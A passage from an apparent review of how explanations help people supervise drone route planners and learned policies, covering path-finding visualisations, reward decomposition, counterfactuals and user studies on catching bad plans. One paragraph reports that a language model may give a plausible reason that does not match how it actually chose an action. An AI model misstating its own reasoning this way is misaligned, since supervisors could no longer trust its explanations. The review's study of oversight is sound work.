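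Both methods need the user to supply an alternative. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (2025) describes an algorithm that generates plausible alternatives itself and gives one short explanation of why the chosen route beats all of them. This would suit a supervisor who finds a route odd but has no alternative in mind.

### Showing that several vehicles won't collide

A supervisor of several vehicles first needs to check whether any of them will collide. A single map does not help much, because two routes can cross even if the vehicles pass the crossing at different times. *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding* (Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) divides the plan into periods and draws one picture for each, so that no routes cross within a picture.

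Suppose one drone flies over a car park 20 seconds after the start and another flies over it at 50 seconds. The first picture would cover the time up to second 49, and the second would start at second 50. The software follows all the routes forward until a vehicle reaches a place that another has already used in the current picture, then starts a new picture. Almagor and Lahijanian proved that this procedure always gives the smallest number of pictures for a given plan, and it takes little computing.

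Finding a new plan that needs few pictures is much harder. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Such a plan may also be slower. In one test with three vehicles, the quickest plan took 46 steps and needed two pictures, while a plan that needed only one picture took 76 steps. Most of the other increases were smaller, for example from 57 steps to 61. *MAPS-X* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) adapts planners that grow trees from random points so that they produce plans with a chosen number of pictures. *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) also adapts a standard method for planning several paths at once.

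Drone plans are hard to show in these pictures. Vehicles that follow each other along a narrow corridor pass through the same places, so the plan needs many pictures. Two routes may also cross on a flat map but be 200 feet apart in height. Almagor and Lahijanian suggest choosing a viewpoint for each picture from which the routes don't cross, but they left the method for later work.

The pictures are also reliable only if the vehicles stay on schedule. If a headwind delays the first drone by 30 seconds, both drones reach the car park together, although each picture looked safe. Routes that don't cross can still run very close to each other. A supervisor would also need to see the closest point of approach, which is where and when two vehicles will be nearest each other, updated as they fly.

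### Planners with no search tree

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives numerical rewards for good results. Training produces a policy, a rule, often a neural network, that turns the current situation into the next action. The policy produces each action without building and comparing whole routes, so there is no tree of candidate routes to display.

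Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a network to steer a simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At each step the aircraft could turn five degrees left or right or keep its heading. The network lost 200 points for entering the zone and 2 for moving away from the target, and earned up to 200 for reaching the target. The researchers then measured how sensitive the network's highest score was to each input, and showed the results in bar charts. The zone's position mattered most as the aircraft passed it, and the target mattered most near the end.

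They interpret this as the network shifting its priorities from safety to reaching the goal. But the environment they describe has one no-fly zone, with a fixed centre and radius. A network trained there never has to learn how to respond if the zone moves, so its sensitivity to the zone's coordinates may be weak evidence of how it avoids the zone. Moving the zone and watching where the aircraft goes would be a better test.

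Mehmeti and colleagues plan to add reward decomposition, which splits the expected reward for each action into named parts. If the total is a sum, then for a situation *s* and an action *a*

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*)

where each *Q* on the right is the future reward that the policy can expect from one aim. For example, going straight might score 40 for delivery, −5 for battery use and −30 for closeness to other aircraft, a total of 5. Turning east might score 35, −9 and −2, a total of 24. The turn is worse for delivery and for the battery, by 9 points together, but 28 points better for separation. The supervisor can see at once that the drone is turning because of another aircraft.

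*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends this by showing when each reward is expected. A supervisor could then see, for example, that the danger is in the next 20 seconds while the battery use is spread over the whole trip. However, developers normally have to build the separate reward components into the system before training. *TalkToAgent* (2025) saves some of this work by using a language model to split the code of an existing reward function into named components. Someone still has to estimate how much future reward each component will bring and check that the names are right.

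A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the situation that would have led to a different action, for example "the drone would have flown straight on if the helicopter had been half a mile further west". *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches for the smallest such change by testing the policy itself on similar situations. It also maps the range of situations in which the action stays the same, which would show a supervisor how close the drone was to doing something else.

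The amount of computing depends on how many features the search has to change. Suppose that ten features describe a situation, and each could take four other values. Then 40 situations differ from the original in one feature, 720 in two and 7,680 in three. Elashkin and Grumberg's method also needs discrete situations, whereas a drone's position and speed vary continuously. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) covers continuous actions, but addresses the slightly different question of what small change to a series of actions would have led to a better result. Dong, Zhang and Feng tested their method on simulated diabetes treatment and a game about landing a spacecraft.

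Counterfactual methods for explaining learned policies are not close to use in a working drone service. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes earlier methods of this kind as confined to simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and notes that there is little work on counterfactuals in the field.

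### When an explanation misstates the policy

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the action. A saved A* search tree is faithful because it is part of that computation. Explanations of learned policies often come from a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the policy. The surrogate can produce a clear explanation based on factors that played no part in the policy's decision.

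The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would be the same as the original model. She concludes that people should use models they can understand directly when the stakes are high. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out her case along with other objections, including a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. But an explanation can leave things out and still be useful, as a map does. A supervisor mainly needs to know whether the explanation is wrong in situations where they might need to step in.

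The usual fidelity measures don't show where an explanation is wrong. *xSRL* (2024) calculates fidelity partly as the share of the policy's actions that the explanation predicts correctly. A surrogate model that predicts 98 out of 100 actions correctly could make both of its mistakes at the edge of a no-fly zone, where the supervisor most needs it to be right. Developers could report fidelity separately for near misses, sensor faults and unusual weather.

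*Why2Speak* (2026) tested a language model that chose an action and gave a reason for it. After training aimed at faithfulness, the stated reason matched the correct one in 47 per cent of cases, up from 38 per cent. The paper points out that, even when the reasons match, the model could have chosen the action in some other way and then written down a plausible reason. This will matter more if drone companies use language models to explain routes in plain English.

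Elashkin and Grumberg test the policy directly, which avoids the surrogate's errors. If their method finds that moving the helicopter would change the action, the policy would in fact act differently.

### Whether people can use the explanations

Technical demonstrations show that software can produce an explanation and how long that takes, but not whether anyone will use it or make better decisions because of it. Mehmeti and colleagues did not test their charts on air traffic controllers. Almagor and Lahijanian argue that their pictures are easy to check because the brain detects crossing lines very early in visual processing. This is plausible, but their experiments measured the plans and did not test people.

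Brandão and colleagues ran a small test with 19 people who had worked with planning algorithms for more than a year. Participants guessed which of two paths was faster, then saw the answer with an explanation. When the explanation gave one smallest map change, their median accuracy was 80 per cent. When it listed every equally small change, sometimes as many as 27, the median was about 65 per cent, the same as for people told only the difference in path cost. Only 12 or 13 people saw each type of explanation, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers suspect that the longer lists overwhelmed people, in which case computing all the explanations took extra time and made the result worse.

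For learned policies, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) found that people identified an agent's preferences better when they saw both its decomposed rewards and the outcome of a different action than when they saw either alone. In the user study for *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), counterfactual images helped people understand the strategies of different agents but did not help them choose the right agent for a task.

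## Untimed laboratory tests of whether people understand the planner

Extra detail about a planner should be most likely to help people who have only one vehicle to think about and plenty of time to read. Researchers have tested this by asking people to answer questions about a planner, predict what it will do, or choose between two planners. Some of the tests had generous time limits. People had an hour for a quiz in one experiment and eight minutes for most decisions in another.

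### A quiz on two planners

Zou and Borst gave 40 people at Delft a quiz to test what they could work out by experimenting with a planner. The participants had a general idea of path planning but no detailed knowledge of the algorithms. Twenty studied Theta*, a relative of A* that can cut across the grid in straight lines. The other 20 studied Informed RRT*, a version of RRT* that samples only inside an ellipse once it has found a route.

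Each participant worked alone in a closed room. After 20 minutes of training on a third algorithm, they had up to an hour to add and remove obstacles on a map, watch the route change and answer the eight questions. These included whether the planner always finds the same route, what limits the route and what the planner's main weakness is. The display then moved up one level at a time until it showed the whole search as an animation, and at each new level participants could keep or change each answer.

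The researchers left out Level 0, which showed only the path, because some people in trial runs explored so much that they couldn't finish on time. The lowest level tested therefore also showed the area the route had to stay within, and there is no score for people who saw only the path.

| Level | What the display added | Theta*: correct | Theta*: confidence (0–100) | Informed RRT*: correct | Informed RRT*: confidence (0–100) |
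|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search space | 32% | 58.5 | 47% | 57.3 |
| 2 | Grid or random points | 42% | 63.2 | 53% | 62.4 |
| 3 | Explored nodes | 44% | 66.2 | 57% | 65.3 |
| 4 | Search tree | 49% | 70.3 | 61% | 69.5 |
| 5 | Search process | 54% | 75.2 | 63% | 72.8 |

Each question is worth 12.5 percentage points, so the Theta* group gained a little under two correct answers from the first level to the last, and the Informed RRT* group gained a little over one. No gain from one level to the next was statistically significant. With Theta*, people did significantly better at Levels 4 and 5 than at Level 1. With Informed RRT*, only the difference between Levels 5 and 1 was significant.

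Zou and Borst measured the size of these effects with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the levels rank in the same order for every participant and 0 if there is no common order. They treat 0.1 as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. For correct answers, *W* was 0.31 with Theta* and 0.21 with Informed RRT*. They suggest that the effects are modest partly because each level adds little to the one before and some questions were too hard.

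The Informed RRT* group scored higher, although the researchers had expected that planner to be harder to understand because its random sampling makes its routes difficult to predict. They think the strategy was obvious because people could see new random points appear on every run. Some people in the Theta* group thought that their planner was searching at random too, because the highlighted cell seemed to jump around the map. One sentence of text could have explained that the highlight moved to the cell with the lowest score each time.

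The quiz may also have favoured Informed RRT*. Zou and Borst note in their appendix that, on the question of whether a planner always finds the same route, seeing two different routes is enough to answer no, but no number of identical routes proves that the answer is yes. They report an effect size of 0.707 for the difference between the planners, which would be large, but applying their formula to 40 people and their p-value of 0.004 gives about 0.45, which is medium.

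### Questions on which the display misled people

More detail led some people to replace right answers with wrong ones because they misread how the detail, though accurate, was drawn. One question asked what the planner's "search nodes" were. In Theta* they are points, but the display coloured the whole grid cell around each point. Many people chose a wrong option that described a node as a region visible from some location, especially after seeing the search tree, in which every node has a clear line of sight to the one before.

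Before Level 2, people watching Theta* saw a route that ran in straight lines past the corners of obstacles, and some concluded that the planner worked from corner to corner. Level 2 added a grid that the route didn't follow. This contradicted their theory without pointing to a better one, and they became more confused until later levels showed how the search used the grid. In the other group, some people were puzzled that the random points and the nodes of the tree weren't always in the same places.

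A supervisor would care most about the quiz question on what limited the route. The answer was the route's maximum length, which could represent a battery's range. This was one of the hardest questions, and people spent a lot of time building obstacle courses to find the answer. The display showed the limit only as an area on the map. Zou and Borst concede that another answer choice, that the route had to stay inside a fixed region, was also true, because a length limit confines the route to an ellipse. They suggest adding a line of text with the current and maximum lengths. For a drone, that might be "2.3 of 2.8 miles", which a supervisor could read in a second or two without knowing anything about search trees.

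Several of the other questions, such as how the planner divides up the map or straightens its tree, are useful to an engineer but would rarely help someone decide whether to call back a drone. The randomness of Informed RRT* matters more to a supervisor. Some people hadn't noticed it at Level 1 and corrected their answers when they saw the random points at Level 2.

### Guessing and practice

The lowest score in the experiment, 32 per cent, is about what a person would get by guessing. Two of the eight questions were true or false and six had four possible answers, so someone who guessed every time would on average score

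(2 × ½ + 6 × ¼) ÷ 8 = 2.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 31 per cent

Participants could also say they were unable to answer, which counted as incorrect. Someone who picked at random among all the options, including that one, would score about 23 per cent.

This doesn't prove that the Theta* group had learned nothing at Level 1. A person who knew three answers and declined to guess the other five would score 37.5 per cent, and would know more than the score suggests. The final scores, meanwhile, are less impressive after allowing for guessing. If people guessed every answer they didn't know, a score of 54 per cent would mean that they knew about a third of the answers, and 63 per cent a little under half.

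The option to decline could also have produced part of the increase. Suppose someone declines four of the four-choice questions at Level 1, but by Level 5 has seen so much that they feel they ought to have an answer, so they guess. On average they gain one correct answer without having learned anything. That adds 12.5 points, more than half of the 22-point rise in the Theta* group. Zou and Borst noticed that people became less sure that a question was unanswerable as the display added information, possibly because they felt that they should be able to answer by then. Counting how many people moved from "unable" to a wrong answer would show how much guessing matters.

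Practice is a bigger problem for the comparison between levels. Everyone saw the levels in the same rising order and answered the same questions five times. By the time they reached Level 5, participants had run the planner an average of about 170 times in the Theta* group and about 315 times in the Informed RRT* group. They might well have improved even if the display had stayed at Level 1 throughout.

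Zou and Borst give two reasons for the fixed order. Each level contains everything in the levels below it, so a person who started at Level 5 would already know what Level 1 had to show. They also argue that people can't forget the earlier information because it stays on the screen, so any improvement must come from what was added. The first is a good reason not to shuffle the levels within one person's session. The second accounts for forgetting, but people could also improve through practice. Separate groups would avoid both problems. One group could spend the hour at Level 1 and another at Level 5, and the difference in their final scores would show the effect of the added detail.

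The researchers varied the order of the questions from person to person. To discourage participants from rushing ahead for more information, they did not reveal what the next level would show. But they did not measure workload, so it is unclear from the scores whether participants at Level 5 found the animation easy to follow or exhausting.

### More confidence in right and wrong answers

Confidence rose with every level in both groups, whether people's answers were right or wrong. The effect on confidence was much more consistent than the effect on correct answers (*W* = 0.63 for Theta* and 0.59 for Informed RRT*). Part of this difference comes from how the two were measured, because confidence can rise by a few points at each level, while the number of correct answers can only rise by whole questions.

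On average, people's knowledge and confidence grew at a similar pace, so the averages don't show that people became more overconfident overall. In the Theta* group, average confidence exceeded the percentage of correct answers by 26.5 points at Level 1 and 21.2 points at Level 5. In the Informed RRT* group, the gap was about 10 points at both levels. These figures are rough, because average confidence probably includes the ratings people gave when they said they couldn't answer.

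However, the extra detail made people more confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones, which could be harmful in a supervisor. Someone who half believes that a drone is avoiding a helicopter will probably check the traffic feed, but someone who is sure of it may not. Zou and Borst suggest either adding still more detail, so that people discover their own errors, or testing people and correcting them. Testing seems better, because further detail led people away from the right answer on the question about search nodes, whereas a trainer who saw the wrong answer could have corrected it in a sentence.

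### The case for stopping at the search tree

Zou and Borst conclude that Level 4, the search tree, balances understanding, computing time and visual complexity well. They add that Levels 2 and 3 might be redundant, but that Level 1 should stay because it shows limits such as the battery, which are a separate kind of information. They suggest that an operator in a hurry couldn't step through the search but could glance at the tree to see where the planner had searched.

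The scores fit this view but don't establish it. Moving from the tree to the animation added 5 points in one group and 2 in the other, and neither gain was significant. But moving from Level 3 to Level 4 added only 5 and 4 points, and those gains weren't significant either. Everyone who saw the tree had already spent time with the grid and the explored nodes, so the experiment can't show how well people would understand the tree without seeing those first. It also didn't test what people understand at a glance, since they spent about eight minutes at Level 4 with Theta* and nearly nine with Informed RRT*.

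When Zou and Borst asked which parts of the display were useful, people rated almost everything highly except the cost values. The planners in the experiment looked only for short paths, so a route's cost was its length, which people could see. Supervisors of a delivery planner that also accounts for energy and risk can't see a route's cost on a map, so they might rate the cost values much higher.

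### Learning to pick the better drone

A person can learn how a planner works and still be a poor judge of its plans. The COGLE project ("common ground learning and explanation") tested judgement more directly. In its simulated missions, AI-controlled drones delivered supplies to field units in the mountains, and people decided which of two drones was better for each mission. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes three kinds of explanation. The first was a written comparison of what each drone did. The second gave the reasons, based on experiments that had established each drone's strengths. The third marked risks on a map.

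In the project's user study, people saw the explanations after making their choice, so that they would learn to identify the better drone by themselves. The explanations had only a small effect, and people still didn't weigh the many factors in complex missions as well as the AI pilots did.

An explanation shown after a decision can help only with later decisions, and the next mission may have different terrain, flight decisions and goals. Suppose a person picks a drone that clips a ridge, and the map then marks the ridge. To do better next time, they would have to infer something general, such as that this drone descends too early. Stefik and colleagues concluded in retrospect that explanations would be more useful before the decision on tasks like this. The person could then use the marked ridge to choose a drone, even if they learned nothing lasting from it.

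The small effect is therefore evidence about the map's value for teaching, and the same map might still help a supervisor who is about to approve a flight.

### Explaining a learned policy to non-experts

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, also showed people explanations after each decision, this time for software that had learned by trial and error. The 124 participants at Oregon State University, none of whom had taken a course on AI, watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the tank had to attack one object on the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies were damaged. Participants predicted the target, gave their reasons, and then saw what the agent did.

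One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw reward bars, which chart the agent's rewards in six parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A third group saw saliency maps, in which the objects that most affect the agent's predictions are brightest. The researchers made the maps by changing one thing about an object, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the predicted score changed. The fourth group saw both.

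At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four basic ideas, such as the agent trying to maximise its score, with small bonuses and deductions for details. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither, and the published statistics imply an average gap of about 23 points. People who had seen only one explanation, whichever it was, did not score significantly higher than those who had seen neither.

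The two explanations need not strengthen each other to produce these results. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen the bars, with or without the maps, against everyone who hadn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for the maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The bars may account for most of the combined group's effect, with the maps adding enough to take it past the significance threshold.

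The bars and the maps did help people notice different things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to being destroyed, 10 had seen the maps. The bars exposed a flaw: the agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because its forecasts included accidents from training, when it had sometimes attacked at random. Only eight people pointed this out, all of whom had seen the bars.

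### Better descriptions without better predictions

The explanations did much less to help people predict the agent's next move. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At four of the decisions, at least 75 per cent of the people given no explanation were already right, so an explanation could add little. At four others, no group did better than chance.

The reward bars did help people predict one unexpected behavior. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, whereas most people expected it to defend its allies. At all three decisions involving enemy tanks, the two groups with bars predicted better than the two without, although at two of these decisions the groups with bars still did no better than chance.

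At three other decisions, the people with both explanations were the least accurate of the four groups, and those with no explanation were the most accurate. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen, while people without explanations used a simple rule, such as attacking the weakest enemy, and were right. Anderson and colleagues attribute the pattern to too much information. It could also be partly luck. If the four groups finished in random order at every decision, this pattern would occur at three or more of the 14 decisions about one time in ten.

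The time people took is better evidence of a burden. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The 30 people in that group made 14 decisions each, so they ran out of time on about 4 per cent of their decisions, compared with less than 1 per cent for everyone else.

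*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) adds workload ratings from the same experiment. People who saw the bars reported more mental demand than those who saw only the maps (a moderate effect size of 0.54). People who saw both explanations also felt more hurried than the sum of the two separate effects would predict.

In 2019, the researchers reported that seeing both explanations slowed people at every decision by more than the delays from the bars and the maps added together. In 2020, they explained that this group could look at four rows of saliency maps, while the group with maps alone could look at one. Some of the additional time may therefore have come from having more to read, rather than from the difficulty of combining two kinds of explanation. A fairer test would give both groups the same maps.

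Another weakness is that the experiment's main comparisons treated each person as independent, even though the researchers assigned explanations at random to sessions of one to six people, and everyone in a session saw the same kind. Anything unusual about a session, such as a confusing answer during the tutorial, could have affected several people at once. This probably matters only a little, because the 124 people were spread across 55 sessions.

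### Can people trust a saliency map?

The saliency maps in this experiment measured how much the agent's forecast changed when the researchers altered an object, though participants heard the simpler explanation that the maps were like "where the eyeballs of the AI fall". An object can change the forecast a lot without changing which target scores best. For example, if every available route passes equally close to a helicopter, the helicopter may lower all their scores and leave the choice unchanged.

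*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to prove wrong. The paper then tested some of these explanations by changing the game and checking whether the agent responded as the explanation implied. It concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring what an agent might be doing than for explaining what it does.

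The earlier *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also found little benefit from saliency maps. People could match the maps to the corresponding scenes from a Pac-Man game, so they were able to read them, but the maps helped them predict the agent's behaviour no more than plain screenshots did. The results varied a lot between scenes, as they did in the tank game.

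*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps as still mainly an exploratory tool for reinforcement learning agents and identifies only two earlier studies that analysed them systematically. The paper develops a way to track what agents focus on, which could help developers diagnose training problems, but it doesn't test whether a supervisor would understand a vehicle any better.

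### Training, audits and live flights

Zou and Borst point out that a planner's procedure is usually fixed, so people can learn it in training and concentrate on the changing situation at work. Training is a good use for the animated search tree. At Level 5, people spent about eight minutes on Theta* and eleven on Informed RRT*. A new supervisor could spend that long before a first shift and wouldn't have to repeat it for every flight.

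But the quiz doesn't measure how much people would remember, because the questions appeared alongside the display. Zou and Borst compare this to an open-book exam. A trainer would want to know how people answer a week later, with the display switched off and on a map they haven't seen. The tank game came closer to such a test, because people made each prediction before seeing its explanation. No group in that game improved with experience.

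Some people also need to examine a plan after the flight. The US Air Force wants to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed fighters. Aerospace America reports that Air Force officials have said the ability to review those flights easily and in detail will be key to making the uncrewed aircraft operational. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who is responsible for acquiring them, put the ability to debrief alongside the autonomy itself. In a debrief, people can replay a search and argue about it without holding up an aircraft. Engineers can also benefit from watching a search. Zou and Borst report that watching two existing planners search gave them the idea for a new one.

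An audit can succeed even if most of the auditors miss the problem. About one in eight people who saw the reward bars in the tank experiment (eight of roughly 60) identified the flaw in the agent's forecasts. If ten such people examined an agent separately, there would be about a 75 per cent chance that at least one would find the flaw. But a flight may have only one supervisor, and if only one in eight people can spot a fault using the display, it would go unnoticed on most shifts.

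The time allowed makes the difference larger. People in the tank game had eight minutes to make a decision. In that time, a drone flying at 30 miles an hour covers four miles, twice the length of the parcel drone's trip. The participants also had nothing else to watch.

None of the quizzes or predictions required anyone to stop a bad plan. In Zou and Borst's experiment, the planner stayed within its limits throughout, so participants could earn a perfect score, and show that they knew the algorithm well, without ever having to reject a route.

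Researchers can measure how much attention an explanation takes by giving people other work to do. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) asked people to supervise a robot while doing a task of their own, and measured trust by their willingness to continue that task. Explaining what to expect from the robot helped counteract the effect of its novelty. The same method could show whether a supervisor who reads about one drone's search tree has enough attention left for the other seven.

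## Experiments on choosing between plans an agent proposes

Several research groups have used much the same task to study how supervisors decide whether to approve a plan. A software agent proposes two plans for using unmanned vehicles on a mission, such as searching a stretch of coast. It labels the one it ranks higher Plan A and the other Plan B. Sometimes Plan B is the better plan, and the person has to notice this and choose it.

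The researchers know which plan is better, so they can measure separately how often people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. In these experiments, Plan B is right whenever Plan A is wrong. A supervisor of delivery drones has a harder job in one respect, because after rejecting a route they may have to find a better one.

### How the agent gets a plan wrong

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used an agent called the Recommender in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. It compares two vehicles on how soon they would arrive, how easily others could discover them and how much fuel they would use. Lower scores are better, and the three scores have different weights in each mission. Symbols on the map mark conditions, such as rain, that change a vehicle's score if they lie on its path.

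Suppose arrival time has most of the weight and the vehicles are equal on everything else. Vehicle 1 scores 5 for time and Vehicle 2 scores 7, where lower is better. But rain on Vehicle 1's path adds 3, so its true score is 8. If the Recommender misses the rain, it will wrongly propose Vehicle 1. The simpler display shows only how much weight the Recommender gives each score. The fuller display adds a bar chart of the scores the Recommender calculated, with a symbol for every condition it took into account. A careful person can see that the rain is on the map but not on the chart.

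In 10% of the missions where the Recommender's advice was correct, it still made a mistake, but one too small to change which vehicle was better. So people who found an error had to work out whether it mattered before rejecting the plan. They had 25 seconds for each mission.

### Reasons and uncertainty

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest gain in rejecting bad plans. Participants defended a military base with air, land and sea vehicles, and completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the basic plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and coverage, in text and a graphic. The third also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information,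 such as the commander's intentions.

The first two columns below come from Bhaskara's 2017 review for the Australian defence department. The third follows from the mix of five good recommendations and three bad ones.

| What the display showed | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
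| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted Plan A every time would have been right on 62.5 per cent of missions, and people who saw only the plans did little better. Seeing the agent's reasons helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones. Showing uncertainty as well made almost no difference to how often they accepted good plans, but they rejected another 14 per cent of the bad ones. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or in workload, which they measured with a questionnaire and eye tracking.

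Participants trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plans alone. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) summarizes two experiments and reports that trust rose with added detail only up to a point, and that showing uncertainty did not raise it further.

The percentages wouldn't apply directly to a delivery service, where far fewer than three plans in eight would be bad. If supervisors behaved the same way when 5 flights in 100 had a bad plan, with the fullest display they would catch four of the five bad plans and reject about 10 good ones. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because errors would be rarer than in the experiment.

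*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar base-defence task to compare a basic display with one that added reasons and another that also added uncertainty. People performed better with more detail, and their trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. People did not report a significant increase in workload, but they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to process.

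A 2016 report by Stowers and others, which Bhaskara describes, also tested forecasts of how well each plan would do. People accepted good plans least often when they saw reasons alone, and most often when they saw reasons, forecasts and uncertainty together. The report did not say whether these differences were statistically significant. People also rated the fullest display lowest for usability, so the display that helped them most may not have been the one they liked best.

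Workload questionnaires don't measure decision time, so people can take longer to decide without reporting that they worked harder. A slower but better decision may be worthwhile when a supervisor has one plan to approve, but when a supervisor has ten drones, the other nine have to wait during each decision.

### More good plans accepted, but no more bad ones caught

Reviewers disagree about what Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues found in a 2021 experiment on choosing the best vehicle for a search. Van de Merwe and colleagues list it among the experiments in which transparency made decisions more accurate. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite it as showing more automation bias, fewer rejections of bad plans and a poorer ability to tell good plans from bad. Both descriptions could be right if one addition to the display improved decisions and another worsened them.

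Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's own results are easier to interpret. They had 131 students complete 100 missions with the simpler display and 100 with the fuller one, and the Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions. With the fuller display, the students accepted more of the good plans, made correct decisions faster and reported slightly less workload, but they did not reject more of the bad plans.

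The researchers measured the size of these effects with Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The increase in good plans accepted had a *d* of 0.70 for people who saw no information about the agent's confidence and 0.57 for those who saw it. The improvement in telling good plans from bad was smaller, at 0.39 and 0.32 respectively, and the drop in workload was smaller still, at 0.16 and 0.20.

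*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six of the group's experiments on this task and found the same pattern. Two of the experiments were new, with 73 and 88 students. On average, fuller displays led people to accept more good plans, decide faster, report less workload and trust the agent more. People also became more inclined to agree with whatever the agent proposed, and they did not catch significantly more bad plans.

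If the extra detail doesn't help a drone company's supervisors catch bad plans, its benefit would have to come from saving them time and preventing them from overriding good plans. Both are useful, but neither is the main reason for having a supervisor.

The source of the errors may explain why Mercado and colleagues found a large gain in rejections and Tatasciore and colleagues didn't. In the base-defence task, the information about the agent's reasoning was always accurate, but the agent didn't have something the person knew, such as the commander's latest intentions. Seeing the agent's reasons could reveal that gap. The Recommender made mistakes in its own calculations, and the chart displayed the results, so a green border could appear around the wrong vehicle's score. To find the mistake, people had to redo part of the calculation from the map, and a neat chart may have discouraged them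 from doing so. An experiment could test this explanation by using the same display for both kinds of error.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested extra information with and without a recommendation. The information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although the researchers had expected it to help more when people had to choose by themselves. People seemed to examine the information more closely without a recommendation, and may have otherwise used it mainly to confirm advice that was usually right.

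### Attempts to make people check

Telling people how confident the agent was did not solve the problem. In the experiment with 131 students, about half also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" confident (a 90 per cent chance of being right) or "somewhat" confident (60 per cent). When it was only somewhat confident, people rejected more bad plans but also more good ones, and were no better at telling the two apart.

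A general warning of this kind is useful only if people know what to do with it. Advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is still right more often than not, so rejecting it without checking makes decisions worse. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on an aircraft. The low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good rule. The information about uncertainty in Mercado's experiment was more specific. Someone who reads that the effect of fog on speed is uncertain at least knows which part of the plan to question.

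*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* found that telling people with inappropriate trust to take their time and check the display did not make their decisions more accurate either.

Extra detail may even reduce checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), people who saw more detail checked the agent less and were no more accurate. People checked more and rejected more bad plans when the stakes were higher. But Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) used the same method, with larger bonus cuts for mistakes on high-risk missions, and found no effect on accuracy.

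Practice seems to make the detail more useful. The 88 students in the 2025 experiment each completed three blocks of 50 missions. In the first block, the fuller display made no difference. In the third, people with the fuller display were better at telling good plans from bad than people with the simpler one (*d* = 0.60), and they made correct decisions faster (*d* = 0.66). Each comparison involved only about 29 people per display, so the effect sizes are uncertain. But a half-hour test of a new display may underestimate how much it would help an experienced supervisor.

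*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports that people were less accurate with 12 seconds per mission than with 25, whichever display they had. Fuller displays improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from the shorter time. Explaining each plan better therefore can't make up for overloading supervisors.

### Rerouting a convoy

The main experimental evidence for showing an intermediate amount of detail comes from two experiments with RoboLeader, the agent that recommended detours for a convoy. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), each participant supervised three vehicles. When RoboLeader recommended a detour, the participant either accepted it or kept to the original route. The advice was right 66 per cent of the time.

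Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer messages from a commander, who sometimes told them whether a danger on the map was real or had already cleared. One group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation, a second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog, and a third saw both, plus the age of the report behind the reason.

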